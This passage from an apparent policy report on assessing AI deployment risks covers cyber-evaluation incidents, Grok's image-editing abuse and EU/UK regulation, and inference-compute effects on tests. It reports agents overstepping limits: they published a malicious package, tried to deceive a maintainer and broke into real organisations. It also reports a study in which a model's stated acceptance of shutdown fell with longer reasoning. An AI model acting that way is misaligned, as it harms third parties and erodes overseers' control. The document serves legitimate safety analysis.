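The tests described so far concern mistakes, hostile outsiders and users with bad intentions. *ChatGPT Agent*, which reviewed OpenAI's system card the week after the launch, objected that OpenAI had not addressed misalignment, in which a model itself acts against its developers' intentions. In July and August 2026, two organisations reported that agents had acted against real people or companies although no user or outsider had told them to.

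AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models, in which agents had to solve a task inside a simulated network. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the open internet so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. No agent broke out of the isolated environment, since the internet connection was open by design.

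Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. These rates are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so one run with such actions made others more likely.

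The setup probably contributed, because the agents were not told to leave outside systems alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that the task had no solution within its intended scope. But some agents went beyond that scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task within it.

AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". A developer that reassesses only new permissions would make the same mistake, because every new model inherits the permissions approved for an older one.

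General security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and AISI ended all the runs within an hour. AISI now plans to monitor such runs as they happen and to require a specific justification for internet access. It already used finer network controls in its other evaluations.

### Internet access that Anthropic had not intended

At Anthropic, the tests were connected to the internet by mistake. The company began to review its records after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

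The models' prompts described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environments. The models also ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its public products, though they kept their safety training.

Four of the six runs involved Opus 4.7 and the same company, and exposed credentials and several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

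In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic's first search had missed the relevant records. A much wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else of similar severity.

Trying to reach an outside address from the test machine before starting the run would have caught the fault. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, with no internet access by default. It also asks them to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the isolation fails, whereas a claim would then be false and the model may draw its own conclusions.

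### Separating the connection from the model

Unlike in ordinary products, these runs gave agents internet access without suitable controls, the cyber classifiers were off, and the agents' task was to attack something. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the same models would misbehave in everyday use. This caveat applies less to some of Anthropic's partners, who receive Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards.

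Neither organisation reports a matched set of runs with the internet off. Anthropic doesn't say how many of its 141,006 runs had a working connection, so dividing six by 141,006 would not give a meaningful rate. Isolation would have kept the agents away from real systems, as Anthropic points out, but they might still have tried to reach them. A proper comparison would run the same models on the same tasks in all four combinations of internet on or off and classifiers on or off. Testers could replace the internet with a replica that records outgoing requests without delivering them. If the true rates were 20% in one condition and 5% in another, they would need about 75 independent runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AISI had 43 runs of Mythos 5, all in one condition.

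Anthropic's September assessment fills part of the gap. Anthropic checked the records of the three main incidents against Fable 5's cyber classifiers and found that the classifiers would have blocked all three. It also reran the models from chosen points in those records with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 kept attacking when similar edits made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

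A further test compared different models on a simulated version of the misconfigured task. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always stated that the environment was simulated before they did harm. They were right in this test, so the 30% rate may not carry over to real systems. xAI's account of the July 2025 Grok posts lacked this kind of comparison between models. The comparison also changed Anthropic's interpretation of its incidents. In July, the company had described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, it also blamed the models for being reckless and for interpreting evidence in ways that favoured continuing.

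By September, it also looked less reassuring that the internal research model had stopped, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the record. One run in which an agent behaves well is weak evidence that the permission was safe.

### Could the user have supplied the tool?

Someone might object that a developer adds no risk by adding a tool, because a capable user could have connected the model to a browser anyway. AISI opened the internet for a similar reason, which was that a real attacker would have access to it. OpenAI's novice study also offers some support, because people with ordinary search engines scored almost as well on average as people with ChatGPT agent, although the agent's safeguards were on.

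The objection is fairly strong for developers who use a model through an API, because they can write their own scaffold and connect whatever tools they like. If the original assessment tested the model with a good browser and a code runner, an official browser tool may add little to what these developers can already do. If it tested the model without tools, the assessment was already incomplete at release, and the new tool is a belated reason to complete it.

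It is weaker for people who use a finished product. Most of them will never build a scaffold, but the product gives them a working one with their accounts already connected. OpenAI listed "broader user reach" among the new risks of ChatGPT agent, compared with the limited preview of Operator. The number of people who can misuse a tool, or fall victim to it, depends on who actually has it.

The objection also concerns only what users do on purpose. In a prompt injection the user is the victim, and a user who could have connected a mailbox may have had good reasons not to. Technical skill does not guarantee control over the result either. AISI supplied the internet access itself, with a security team and an isolated environment, and still did not anticipate that its agents would use the connection to target real people.

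## Grok's image-editing function and the duty to assess new functions

In December 2025, X made it easy to edit other people's photographs with Grok. Software that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude was already available elsewhere. By mid-January Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, had fined one such "nudification" site for lacking robust age checks. A determined user could therefore have made similar images without X, but X already brought together the photographs, many of the people in them and a large audience.

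### The release, the surge and the restrictions

X had let users generate images with Grok since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). It added an "edit image" feature in the second half of December 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *'No Place In Europe'*. Users could then tag Grok, briefly describe a change and get an altered picture of somebody else. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users had Grok edit images of children to undress them, put them in sexualised positions and sometimes show them suffering physical harm.

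The surge began some days after the release. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates its start to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. On 5 January, Ofcom contacted X and demanded an explanation by 9 January. X restricted the feature on 8 January. By 15 January, X said it had put measures in place to stop people from using the Grok account to create intimate images of others.

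Demand could jump on 31 December without any further change to the software. A gradual rollout like the one Anthropic promised for Claude Code might have caught few problems in the first week, because few people had yet thought of using the feature this way. Testers therefore have to try the requests users could make before a launch like this one, as well as watch what the first users do.

### Estimates of scale

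The Decoder, citing the *New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, reports that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women on X in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. The CCDH also found that about 65% of Grok's images contained sexualised depictions of men, women or children. The first figure covers only women and the second also covers men and children, so dividing one by the other does not give the total number of images.

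Vergnolle also cites a CCDH figure of at least 23,000 images of children, which she describes as child sexual abuse material. Regulators in Brussels and London use the more cautious phrase "may amount to", because an image can be sexualised without meeting the legal definition of such material.

These counts are a better measure of the number of images than of the number of victims, because one person may appear in many images and some people, including Musk, edited pictures of themselves. The number of images made without consent is therefore lower than the total, but the counts don't show by how much.

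The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, beginning on 25 December, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Posts can reveal requests that Grok refused, which a count of published images would miss. The start date also gives researchers some days of ordinary use to compare with the surge. Neither method captures images that people made privately in the separate Grok app.

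### Whether the image model had changed

xAI changed how people accessed its image model in December, but it is unknown whether the new feature used an existing model or new weights released with it. Neither the European Commission nor Ofcom has addressed this question in its announcements.

The filters may also have changed. NDTV Profit quotes Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, condemning a "spicy mode" in Grok that showed explicit content, some of it with childlike images. Vergnolle argues that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built". Removing them would have changed the configuration, but if xAI never built them, the weakness was there from the start and the editing feature exposed it. She also cites accusations that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material, which, if true, would mean that part of the fault lies in the weights.

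xAI could settle the matter by running the same photographs and requests through the image models from before and after the release, each with the old and the new filters. If only the filters made a difference, the model was not the cause. If none of the four combinations differed much, the likeliest explanation would be that the feature simply made an existing ability easier to use.

### The wording of Article 34

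X has a legal duty to assess the feature under Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022). The article requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the "systemic risks" of their services in the EU at least once a year, and also "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The risks include harm to human dignity, privacy and the rights of the child.

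A new functionality, meaning something new the service lets people do, triggers the duty whether or not the model's weights have changed. If X added a button that let any user edit any photograph, and the likely impact was critical, X had to assess the risks first, even if the model behind the button was a year old.

Two parts of the wording are open to dispute. The first is "likely", which requires a forecast, so the flood of images in January does not by itself prove that X should have expected it. X could argue that Grok had generated images on the platform for over a year without anything comparable happening. That argument is fairly weak, because altering a photograph of a real person carries an obvious risk that inventing a picture does not, and some people had already used nudification tools to make fake nude images of real people.

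The other condition is that the impact must fall on risks "identified pursuant to this Article". Article 34 itself lists risks that every assessment must include, so a platform could not escape the duty to assess a new feature by claiming that it had never identified one of those risks.

The word "functionalities" fits less well when a platform replaces the model behind an existing function. For example, X also announced that it would switch to a Grok-based recommender system, the software that chooses which posts people see. The switch doesn't let users do anything new, so it is debatable whether it counts as a new functionality. The Commission could still extend the investigation it opened in December 2023 to cover the switch, and did so, because the general duty in Article 34 covers the "functioning" of a service and its algorithmic systems. The yearly assessment would therefore have to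 cover such a change, but problems with the new model could go unassessed for up to a year.

### The Commission's case

*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 26 January 2026) lists two obligations that X may have breached. X must assess and mitigate the risks of Grok's functionalities on its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being. Before deploying any Grok functionalities with a critical impact, X must also send the Commission a special risk assessment of them.

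The second point concerns an existing obligation to write a report, though some reports treat it as a new order. The Commission is investigating whether X met that obligation. The Commission also refers to "Grok's functionalities" in general, so its case may cover features that X launched before December.

The Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised", which is a reason to investigate, not a finding that X broke the law. As of 3 December 2026, the investigation was still under way, according to Vergnolle. Press reports often mention the Commission's €120 million fine against X alongside Grok, but that fine dates from December 2025 and concerns deceptive design, advertising records and researchers' access to data. The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies for those breaches in July 2026 (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin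 2025*, 2026). In December 2026, inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* still listed the fine as X's only one under the Act.

X's yearly reports are the best public evidence of what it assessed. Vergnolle found that in three of them X never mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as low risk because it considered its controls adequate. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. This is her reading of the law, ahead of a fuller study, and the Commission has not yet ruled on it.

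Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, write that X acknowledges in its 2026 report that AI features make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. But X treats this mostly as a problem of images made elsewhere, even though the case against it concerns images made by its own chatbot.

Outside auditors review these reports every year, but they may not fill the gap. Scott and Jahangir found that many auditors declined to judge matters that regulators were investigating, because the regulators held information the auditors lacked. A platform can therefore face less independent scrutiny while a case is open.

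The investigation has lasted more than ten months, while the worst of the surge lasted nine days. According to inSüdthüringen, the Commission generally responds to complaints about its pace by saying that its decisions must hold up in court. An EU ban on nudification tools took effect the week Vergnolle published her article, but she doubts that new rules will help much unless the EU vigorously enforces the ones it has.

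### Ofcom's case and X's reply

Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January, two weeks before the Commission. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a platform must update its risk assessment before it makes any "significant changes" to its service. This duty covers more changes than Article 34 does, since a change can be significant without having a critical impact. In October, Ofcom began to investigate under the same duty whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of Instagram Instants before releasing it.

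Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a case page updated on 14 October, lists the Grok case as open. Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and related complaints. It set aside X's duties to protect children from harmful content after X fixed a fault that had let some accounts see pornography without an age check, and it has made no finding on whether X met those duties. Ofcom says the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

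If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before making a final decision. It had not issued a notice by October. If the final decision goes against X, Ofcom could fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, compared with up to 6% under the EU law.

X's clearest public reply is its January statement that it had put measures in place. The statement covers the repair, but not whether X assessed the feature before releasing it. X answered Ofcom's first questions by the deadline, but Ofcom's announcements do not include its answers. X did not immediately comment when Ofcom published its October update, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. CNA adds that Reuters had found Grok still generating sexualised images of people even when the user said those people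 had not consented. CNA does not date those tests, so they are weak evidence about Grok in October, but they suggest that a repair needs its own test before anyone relies on it.

### How placement raises harm

Suppose people make n editing requests a day, a share p of them produces an abusive image, and an average of v people see each abusive image. The requests then produce np abusive images a day, which get npv views. A test of the model with its filters estimates p. Where a company deploys the model mostly affects n and v.

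For example, suppose that a separate app receives 10,000 editing requests a day, that 5% produce abusive images and that ten people see each one. This makes 500 images and 5,000 views a day. If a social network offers the same model with the same filters, receives a million requests and shows each image to 100 people, the result is 50,000 images and five million views. Views have risen a thousandfold, although p has not moved. (Views are only part of the harm, since people may suffer from knowing that such an image exists.)

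Where the function is placed can also raise p. When requests and results are public, users can copy wording that got past the filters, and the person in the photograph may be reading the same thread. But moderators and researchers can find public images more easily than private ones.

Even a low failure rate matters at this scale, as it does with prompt injection. If a new filter had stopped 99% of the sexualised images of women that Grok published during the surge, about 2,000 a day would still have appeared.

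A suitable assessment would have started with photographs of adults who had agreed to take part. Testers could have asked Grok, in many wordings, to undress the people pictured and counted how often it did so. They could then have used X's records of how often people tag Grok to forecast how many such images it would produce each day. They could also have posted test images to a closed copy of the site and timed their removal. Testing for sexual images of children needs another method, because UK law forbids possessing such images even if a machine made them. Testers could check whether the system detects a child in an ordinary photograph and blocks a revealing edit before it creates any image.

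Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If that is right, the team was probably too small to assess the image-editing function properly or to deal with its consequences.

### Platforms and developers

Article 34 binds X because X is a very large platform. The Commission designated it as one in April 2023, when it had 112 million monthly users in the EU, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). Article 34 does not bind companies merely for developing models. The AI Act, a separate EU law, sets rules for model developers.

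In the UK, this distinction limits what Ofcom can do. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act covers such images only if users can share them with each other or find them through a search. (Pornographic images fall under separate rules on age checks.) If the same model produced the same illegal picture from the same request, Ofcom could therefore act if the picture appeared on X but not if it stayed in a private chat. The UK's data protection regulator is less restricted and is investigating both X and xAI, including whether they built suitable safeguards into Grok.

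Ofcom obtained some changes to standalone Grok by negotiation. It reported in October that SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, had blocked people from using the service to generate or view images of real people in revealing clothes. The company later stopped users with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images on the service. Because that restriction depends on location, test results from Britain may not apply in other countries.

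A developer that sells image editing to other companies through an API has no duty under Article 34, and neither does a small app that buys it. If a very large platform buys it, the platform must assess the risks, although the developer may know much more about how the model fails. X and xAI both belong to Musk, so X could probably have got that information easily. A platform with an unrelated supplier would need a contract that gives it the supplier's test results and advance notice of model changes.

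## Reasoning effort, inference compute and scaffolds

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games in one scaffold and 99.9% in another. The weights and tool access were the same, but the scaffolds differed in how much of its earlier thinking the model could still use.

The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the player must work out each game's rules and goal by playing. The score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with human players. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives results for both scaffolds. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for it. For Astra, this harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and used compaction, which replaces older parts of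 a long conversation with a summary.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
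| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, so its scores can be compared fairly across models. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with its developer's own context features, which is closer to what customers get. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the lower score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet made this mistake in its launch coverage.

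The table also shows that the effect of reasoning effort depends on the scaffold. Raising effort from low to max added 45 points in the Standard harness and less than one point in the Provider Adapter, where scores were already close to the maximum. A developer that tested reasoning effort only in the Provider Adapter would conclude that it hardly matters.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and enabling compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI chose the settings and ran the test itself, but ARC Prize's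 results for Astra are consistent with its finding. Claude Code's caching bug had discarded earlier reasoning by accident, and there too the model lost track of its work.

### Ways to spend more computation

A developer or user can use more computation without changing a model's weights, for example by raising the reasoning effort. *GIM* (2026) reports that going from low to high effort improved some models by about as much as the gap between two frontier models. A larger token budget lets an agent take more steps before the scaffold stops it. The scaffold can also let the model submit another answer, or run several copies on the same problem in parallel. Better context management can make this computation more useful, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once and a long run will exceed that limit.

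McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods at AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, far larger token budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens increased scores by 11.7 points on average, although the test used only twelve problems. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, raising it from 16,000 to ten million tokens increased scores by only 0.3 points.

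The best way to divide a budget also varies by benchmark. When the researchers split the same total budget into ten runs, the average chance of at least one correct answer on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath it rose by less than three points, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long run than with ten short ones. A tester who increases only the number of attempts can therefore miss what the model could do with a larger budget per attempt.

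### Repeated attempts

If a model has a chance p of solving a task in one attempt, its chance of failing is 1 − p. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 2% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A test with one attempt would almost always record a failure, even though a user who made 50 attempts would probably succeed. To compare two scores, a reader therefore needs to know how many attempts each test allowed. For example, Willison reports that Astra scored 99.2% within four attempts on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software. If its attempts were independent and all the tasks equally hard, a 70% chance of success per attempt would be enough for that score.

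Tasks are rarely equally hard, though, and when the chance of success varies between tasks, the formula overstates the benefit of repetition. Suppose a model solves 2% of tasks on average. Putting that average into the formula gives 64% after 50 attempts. But if the model always solves two tasks in a hundred and never solves the rest, it will still have solved only 2%. If it has a 4% chance on half the tasks and none on the others, it will have solved about 43%. The tester therefore has to estimate p for each task.

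Attempts on the same task may not be independent either. A model with a mistaken idea may keep giving the same wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when three submissions in a row had the same meaning. When the model got no feedback on correctness, this rule ended at least 92% of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and the programming test SWE-Bench Pro. Restarting without the earlier conversation can help, but the new run uses the same weights and may repeat the mistake. Dependence can also make success more likely, as when agents in AISI's July runs found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

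Even independent attempts help only if someone can recognise a correct answer. Fifty attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, produce one correct answer on average, but a user who picks one at random still has only a 2% chance of being right. A perfect checker raises that chance to 64%. A checker that accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones is much less useful, because only about 29% of the answers it accepts will be correct.

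McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a checker helps by telling models whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. When they counted only the first or last answer of runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

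### Cyberattack tests at larger token budgets

Cyberattackers can often check an attempt by trying it on the target, because it either works or fails. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the company Irregular, compared models released before and during November 2025. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models made better use of the extra tokens. The samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

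AISI later expressed the effect as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the estimated horizon at the frontier from about two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since AISI says elsewhere that its longest task takes 12 hours. Progress also appears faster at the larger budget, where the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper.

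These tasks were mostly self-contained. To measure longer attacks, AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on this network and a smaller industrial one. Increasing the number of tokens from 10 million to 100 million brought gains of up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

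AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. No model AISI tested finished with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no complete attack for any of them. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview that did better, but its weights may have differed, so extra computation doesn't necessarily explain the improvement.

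A tester can check whether a budget was large enough by looking at the slope of the results where the test stopped. McFadyen and colleagues calculate

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

where y(B) is the score at the full budget B and y(B/2) is the score at half of it. This gives the number of points that a tenfold increase would add if the last part of the trend continued. For example, if the score rose from 60% to 62% when the budget last doubled, g is about 6.6. The researchers describe growth as weak when g is below one. All ten models they checked on AISI's self-contained cyber tasks were still above that level at 50 million tokens, so even these expensive tests gave only a lower bound on what the models could do.

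A developer may have approved an agent based on a 5% success rate at two million tokens. In AISI's illustration, such a model might reach 30% at 50 million. If the developer then raises the product's token limit, the old result no longer covers the product, even though the model and its tools are the same.

### Longer reasoning and conduct

More computation usually makes a model more capable or changes little, but it can make the model's conduct better or worse. Longer reasoning can help a model notice that a request is harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on requests whose harmful purpose the model had to infer from a long text. Higher reasoning effort made its answers much safer at every text length. Most of the improvement came between low and medium effort, and some failures remained at high effort.

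More reasoning may also weaken the influence of a bad instruction. In a preliminary experiment in *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), a mandate to pursue profit made o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, about 20 percentage points more permissive at low and default reasoning effort but only three points more permissive at high effort. This result is tentative because each condition had only ten trials. xAI's Grok 4 Fast likewise gave fewer dishonest answers with reasoning on than off.

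Extra reasoning can make a model less likely to follow safety rules when it is under pressure to complete a task. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that high pressure lowered the safety adherence score of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from 0.711 to 0.545. Adding a self-reflection step lowered the score further and helped the model achieve more of its goals. The paper attributes this to more capable models using their reasoning to justify breaking the rules. GPT-4o has no built-in reasoning stage, so this is weak evidence about the effort settings of current models.

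The most direct study of reasoning length, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), also tested an earlier generation of models. The team, which included Anthropic staff and members of the company's fellowship programme, varied how much models reasoned and looked for tasks on which longer reasoning worsened results. Claude Opus 4 counted two pieces of fruit almost perfectly without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% when it reasoned at length about irrelevant mathematics in the question.

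They also asked models multiple-choice questions about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and barely changed for DeepSeek R1. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny any wish to continue. With long reasoning, it often expressed reluctance but questioned whether the feeling was real.

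This result warrants caution because Gema and colleagues chose the task for its clear trend from a set of 15 safety-related tasks, most of which showed flat or noisy results. The questions also measured what models say about being switched off, which may differ from what they would do to prevent it. The study still shows that the effect of reasoning length can depend on the model, so a developer cannot assume that a result for one model applies to another.

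Newer studies look again at the effect on accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) finds that models begin to overthink easy problems at about 2,000 tokens and hard ones at about 8,000. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) extends the work on harmful overthinking to more recent reasoning models, including some that handle images. Neither measures conduct, so neither tests whether the self-preservation result holds for newer models.

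*RT-Safe* (2026) tests eight models on physical safety by having them guide an agent through a simulated environment that keeps changing while they think. One model, labelled "Sol", had a collision figure of 36.8 at low effort, 28.2 at medium and 31.5 at a higher setting. Longer reasoning may have improved its choices but also slowed its responses. With only 36 episodes at each setting, the difference between medium and higher effort could be chance.

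Low effort was the provider's default for Sol, so a safety test run only at a higher setting would have missed the worst of the three results. Testing at the highest setting makes sense for finding out what a model can do, but a test of how it behaves should include the default and the lowest and highest settings users can choose.

### Training-compute thresholds

Some laws decide whether a model needs special scrutiny by how much computation went into training it. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in a California law. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that using more computation after training could undermine this approach.

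In a later version of the argument, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) notes that regulators use training compute as a proxy for capability. If users can increase capability by running a model for longer, a model below a training-compute threshold may perform like one above it. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference compute can improve capability as much as three to ten times more training compute. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute to match one trained with 10²⁷.

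Ord does not conclude that regulators should abandon the thresholds. Models with more training also benefit from extra inference, and performance often plateaus as computation increases. He suggests judging models by tests with large inference budgets, or adding a lower training threshold for models designed to use a lot of inference. The lower threshold would cover more of the risk but complicate the rules.

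Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested the argument against published benchmark scores and found it weaker than Ord had suggested. Models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget, and returns diminished in every period he examined. He estimates that offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute, although the two token counts in his example differ by a factor of only about 14.

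At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, making up for Ord's thousandfold gap in training would take about 16,000 times more inference, not far from Ord's figure of 10,000. They disagree mainly about whether a model can use that much extra computation before its performance stops improving. Ruiloba Portilla's benchmarks suggest it usually cannot. AISI's cyber tests, where all ten models were still improving, suggest the answer depends on the task.

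Cost is another possible limit. Running a model for 100 times longer leaves enough chips for only a hundredth as many copies, so Ord expects expensive inference to slow the spread of new abilities and favour people who can pay. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described an OpenAI tier at ten times the price as an early sign of this inequality.

High cost protects better against widespread use than against a single attack. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Bowley (2026) reports in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that Opus 4.6's best run on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens completed 22 of the 32 steps for about $80. If a $10 run has a 2% chance of success, an attacker needs an average of 50 independent runs, costing $500, for one success. That might make thousands of attacks on low-value targets unprofitable,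 but it would hardly deter someone with one valuable target. Ord recognises this exception, noting that a person seeking a biological weapon may need good answers to only a few questions.

Falling prices also weaken the protection. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one index of benchmarks has been falling by a median factor of about 73 a year, though his estimates vary widely with the method and the score. At that rate, an $80 run would cost about $1 after a year. A developer that approved a system partly because an attack was expensive should revisit that judgement when it cuts prices, even if it changes nothing else.

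### When a higher default matters

Raising the default effort gives nothing new to a user who had already chosen the higher setting. If the developer tested dangerous capabilities at that setting before release, with a good scaffold and enough compute, it has little reason to repeat those tests. But raising the maximum effort, the token limit or the number of parallel attempts can give even the most determined user more capability than before.

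But a default also determines the setting for everyone who doesn't choose one. Most Claude Code users, for example, stayed at the lower default of March 2026. Other companies' products may also switch to a new default automatically if their software never specified a setting. As with the router, the overall failure rate depends on the share of requests handled at each setting. If a model mishandles 1% of requests at medium effort and 2% at high effort, a new default that raises the share at high effort from 10% to 90% increases the overall rate from 1.1% to 1.9%, although every user has the same options as before. If the model behaved better at high effort, the same change would reduce failures.

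Results from people who chose high effort may not predict this effect, because those people probably had harder tasks or more technical skill than the people who will now receive high effort by default. The developer can sample requests from users who kept the old default, run them at both settings and compare the model's conduct. It should use the product's own scaffold, since Astra's results show how much the effect of effort can depend on the scaffold.

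## The EU rules: new tools and more inference compute as grounds for an updated report

In the EU, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, names extra tools and extra inference compute as possible reasons to assess a model again. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out these rules in its safety and security chapter, which is for companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The AI Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

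Article 55 of the Act requires these companies, which it calls providers, to evaluate their models and to assess and reduce the risks. Signing the Code is voluntary. It gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies, although following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other adequate means.

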